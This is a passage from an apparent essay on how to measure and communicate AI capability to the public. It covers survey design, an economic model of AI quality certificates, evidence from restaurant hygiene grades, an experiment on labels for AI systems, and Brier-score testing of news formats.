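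The 39% is the share of adults who said they expected the discovery, not the average chance they gave it. Suppose people say they expect it when they think the chance is above 50%. If every adult's estimate then rose from 45% to 55%, the share would jump from zero to 100%. If estimates instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average would be about 46% for the public and 70% for the staff, so a 52-point gap in answers would come from only a 24-point gap in beliefs. The survey would have to ask for probabilities to show whether this is the case.

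Many popular poll questions have no right answer. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a sentiment index of 42 out of 100 from an October poll of over 7,300 adults. The index is useful to a politician, but the sentiment it measures can't be right or wrong. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Their answers can't be checked either, unless someone recorded their earlier expectations. Better information about capability would not remove all disagreement, because people can agree on what AI can do and still disagree about whether it is good for them. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center said the public fears AI will erode human abilities, while experts are far more optimistic.

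A survey question can also have a right answer but test the wrong knowledge. In April, YouGov (2026) found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew that LLM stands for "large language model". But people can know what the abbreviation means without knowing what the systems can do, and vice versa.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, used a more informative design. It listed actions and asked whether AI "already can" do each one, would be able to within some number of years, or never would. In its report, the institute marked the actions that AI could already perform and sorted people into three categories of knowledge. Anyone repeating the survey would need to update the answer key, since a correct "not yet" from October 2025 may be wrong a year later.

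A survey that asks people what AI can do should include things it can't do, or people who say yes to everything will look well informed. One simple score is the percentage of real capabilities a person recognises minus the percentage of false ones they accept. With five of each, someone who says yes to all ten scores 100 − 100 = 0, and someone who says no to all ten also scores 0. A person who recognises four real capabilities and accepts one false one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Publishing both percentages also shows whether people mostly overrate or underrate AI.

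### When only some people understand the certificate

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model a market in which certificates are truthful but only some users can interpret them. Two companies each choose between offering an ordinary AI system and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. Every user notices the delay. Before choosing, only users who understand the certificate notice the reliability. Averaged over all users,

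perceived advantage = *λv* − *ℓ*

where *λ* is the share of users who understand, *v* is the value of the gain in reliability and *ℓ* is the cost of the lower speed. If *v* is 10 and *ℓ* is 3, then at equal prices the better system looks better on average only if more than 30% of users understand the certificate. Its real advantage is 7 for everyone who uses it, including those who can't read the certificate.

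A company can spend money on clearer certification to raise *λ*, but this may not be profitable. Suppose only 10% of users understand and the companies can't change that. While both sell the ordinary system, which costs nothing to run, each charges 5 and has half the market, so each earns 2.5 per potential user. If one company upgraded to the better system, which costs 1 per user to run, it would still charge 5 under the model's formulas but keep only 40% of users. It would earn 1.6 per potential user before development costs, so it doesn't upgrade.

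Yet the upgrade would benefit society. Each user of the better system would gain 6 after subtracting the delay and the running cost. Since 40% of users would switch to it or stay with it, the benefit averages about 2.35 per potential user, after subtracting a little for people who end up with a company they like less. So the upgrade is worth making if development costs less than 2.35. Zhang and colleagues call this situation a quality trap. If development cost 1, just over two-thirds of users would have to understand the certificate before a company could profit from upgrading.

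Governments have three options in the model. Standardised certificates raise the share of users who understand. A minimum quality standard works even if no users understand, but it requires both companies to pay for development, which in this example is worthwhile only if it costs each of them less than 3. Liability makes unreliable systems more expensive to supply, so it also works without relying on users. Zhang and colleagues favour minimum standards where nearly every use is high-stakes, as in medicine, and suggest lowering the liability of companies that pass an audit.

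Zhang and colleagues present a theoretical model without data. They assume two companies, one round of competition and certificates that are always truthful, and real markets may behave differently. Their users are also choosing a product, which voters aren't doing. But information still changes voters' average belief less when only some of them understand it. Suppose a report justifies raising the probability of an acceleration from 30% to 67%, but only one reader in five can interpret it. If the others ignore it, the average belief among readers rises to only about 37%.

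### Letter grades in restaurant windows

A letter grade is meant to bring *λ* close to 100%. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display at the entrance, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. They also reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. A 2005 study by Paul Simon and colleagues put the fall at 13%.

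These results made the grades a standard example of successful disclosure, but the evidence that they reduced illness has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), with more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. If an outbreak raises an area's cases from the usual 100 a year to 125, the return to normal is a 20% fall that can be mistaken for an effect of the grades. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California doesn't prevent this mistake, because the outbreak was concentrated in the south. When Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they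 found the same apparent benefit.

The reanalysis undermines the claim about illness but leaves intact the finding that customers responded to the grades. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) still cites the Los Angeles research as evidence that visible grades shift demand towards cleaner restaurants. But customers may also respond to grads that contain little information. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a study of ten jurisdictions, found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego got an A, and that a good score in New York did not meaningfully predict later cleanliness. Grades can saturate as benchmarks do, and this can happen without any restaurant becoming cleaner if inspectors avoid giving bad grades.

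### Labels on AI systems

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment on labels for AI systems. Over ten rounds, participants made decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake, and they could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were bad and whether participants saw no labels, each system's accuracy, or its accuracy and a data-quality score, which represented how well the system would cope with new cases.

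Without labels, people used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. They learned only slightly from experience. A label showing only accuracy helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The label helped less when most systems were bad. It changed which systems people chose, but not how often they used AI.

People who saw both scores had full information and avoided the bad systems, but they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had handed over everything. They may have disliked the risk or wanted to decide for themselves. A public agency that publishes good labels should therefore not judge the labels by how many people start using AI.

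The labels in this experiment had an advantage over most capability scores because they described accuracy on the task the participant was about to do. For a tenant with a question about her lease, the nearest equivalent would be a label showing the chatbot's accuracy on housing law, as checked by housing lawyers.

### Four ways to report a capability gain

News about AI capability usually takes one of four forms, and each can mislead people in its own way:

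| Format | Example | What readers may wrongly conclude | What to print beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Anthropic's risk rating for automated research stayed at "low" in August | Nothing has changed | The estimate behind the grade and its distance from the next one |
| Trend line | Time horizons double about every 3.6 months | The trend is certain to continue, and AI is reliable at the lengths shown | The success rate, the uncertainty and the actual values |
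| Worked task | Three people and Claude constructed a Hadamard matrix of order 668 | AI usually solves such problems | The number of attempts and the help it had |
| Human job | AI can finish a task that takes a programmer a week | AI can replace the programmer | Parts of the job that AI still does badly |

Few experiments compare these formats on AI news, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects. The choice of axis strongly affects how well people read trend lines. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (2020), Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed Americans the same death counts on either an ordinary axis or a logarithmic one, where each equal step multiplies the count by the same factor. Asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of people with the ordinary axis answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic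 one.

An ordinary axis can also mislead when growth is fast, because readers may think that nothing happened until recently. If time horizons grow tenfold a year and the latest point is 10 centimetres high, last year's is 1 centimetre high and the one before is 1 millimetre high. A newspaper could avoid both problems by printing the values in words, such as two hours last year and twenty hours this year.

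An example of a task an AI has completed is easy to grasp, but people generalise from it as if a person had done the task. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), using about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations after seeing an answer to one question. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because its successes lead people to trust it on questions it gets wrong. Adding a percentage to the example may not be enough to correct this. In experiments from 1994, Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt found that quotations from a few individuals affected people's sense of majority opinion more than the stated figures did.

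Comparisons with a human job can mislead experts as well. Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists rested on AI's progress in reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors. An honest report would name the task and leave out the job title unless somebody has tested the whole job. It could combine a task, a trend and a limit:

> In November 2026 the best AI systems could finish some computing tasks that take a person about a week. The length of task they can manage has been doubling roughly every four months. They do worse at work that needs judgement. None of six leading systems met one research group's standard for its own employees on any task tested.

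Whether people believe a capability claim may also depend on who makes it. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. The question was about decision-making rather than honesty, but the ranking suggests that people would be more receptive to numbers from an evaluator or a university than to the same numbers from a developer.

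### Finding out whether people learned anything

Whoever publishes such a message should first test it on a sample of people. They can ask them for probabilities on questions that will resolve within a few months, show the message to a random half, and then ask everyone again. Once the answers are known, they can compare the two groups' Brier scores, where lower is more accurate.

Polls about future events often fail to ask how likely people think an outcome is. For Verasight's *2026 Predictions* (2026), 2,000 US adults picked the album they thought would win at the Grammys. A pick doesn't show whether the respondent gave that album a 30% or a 90% chance.

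The questions need to include milestones that AI will probably miss, or a message can score well just by making people more excited. Suppose one milestone happens and another doesn't:

| Average person | Chance given to the milestone that happens | Chance given to the one that doesn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 30% | 30% | 0.29 |
| After a message that makes AI sound impressive | 60% | 60% | 0.26 |
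| After a message that explains its strengths and limits | 60% | 20% | 0.10 |

The two messages would score equally well on a test that covered only the milestone that happened. Two questions are also too few in practice, because one surprise could decide the result. Twenty or more, from several fields, would be safer.

The organisers should score each person separately and average the scores. If half the public is certain that a milestone will happen and the other half is certain it won't, the average probability is 50%, which gets a respectable score of 0.25. The individual scores average 0.5, which correctly reflects that half the people were completely wrong.

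A comparison group that doesn't see the message is also important, because beliefs about AI can change quickly without one. Park reports that when the pollsters repeated Anthropic's questions in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month. A ministry that ran a campaign in those weeks without a comparison group could have credited the campaign with the whole increase.

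With about 1,100 people in each group, the test would usually detect an improvement of 0.03 in the average score, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The organisers should also ask both groups new questions some months later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, most of AI's effect on opinion had worn off by then, and what people learn from a message about capability may fade too.
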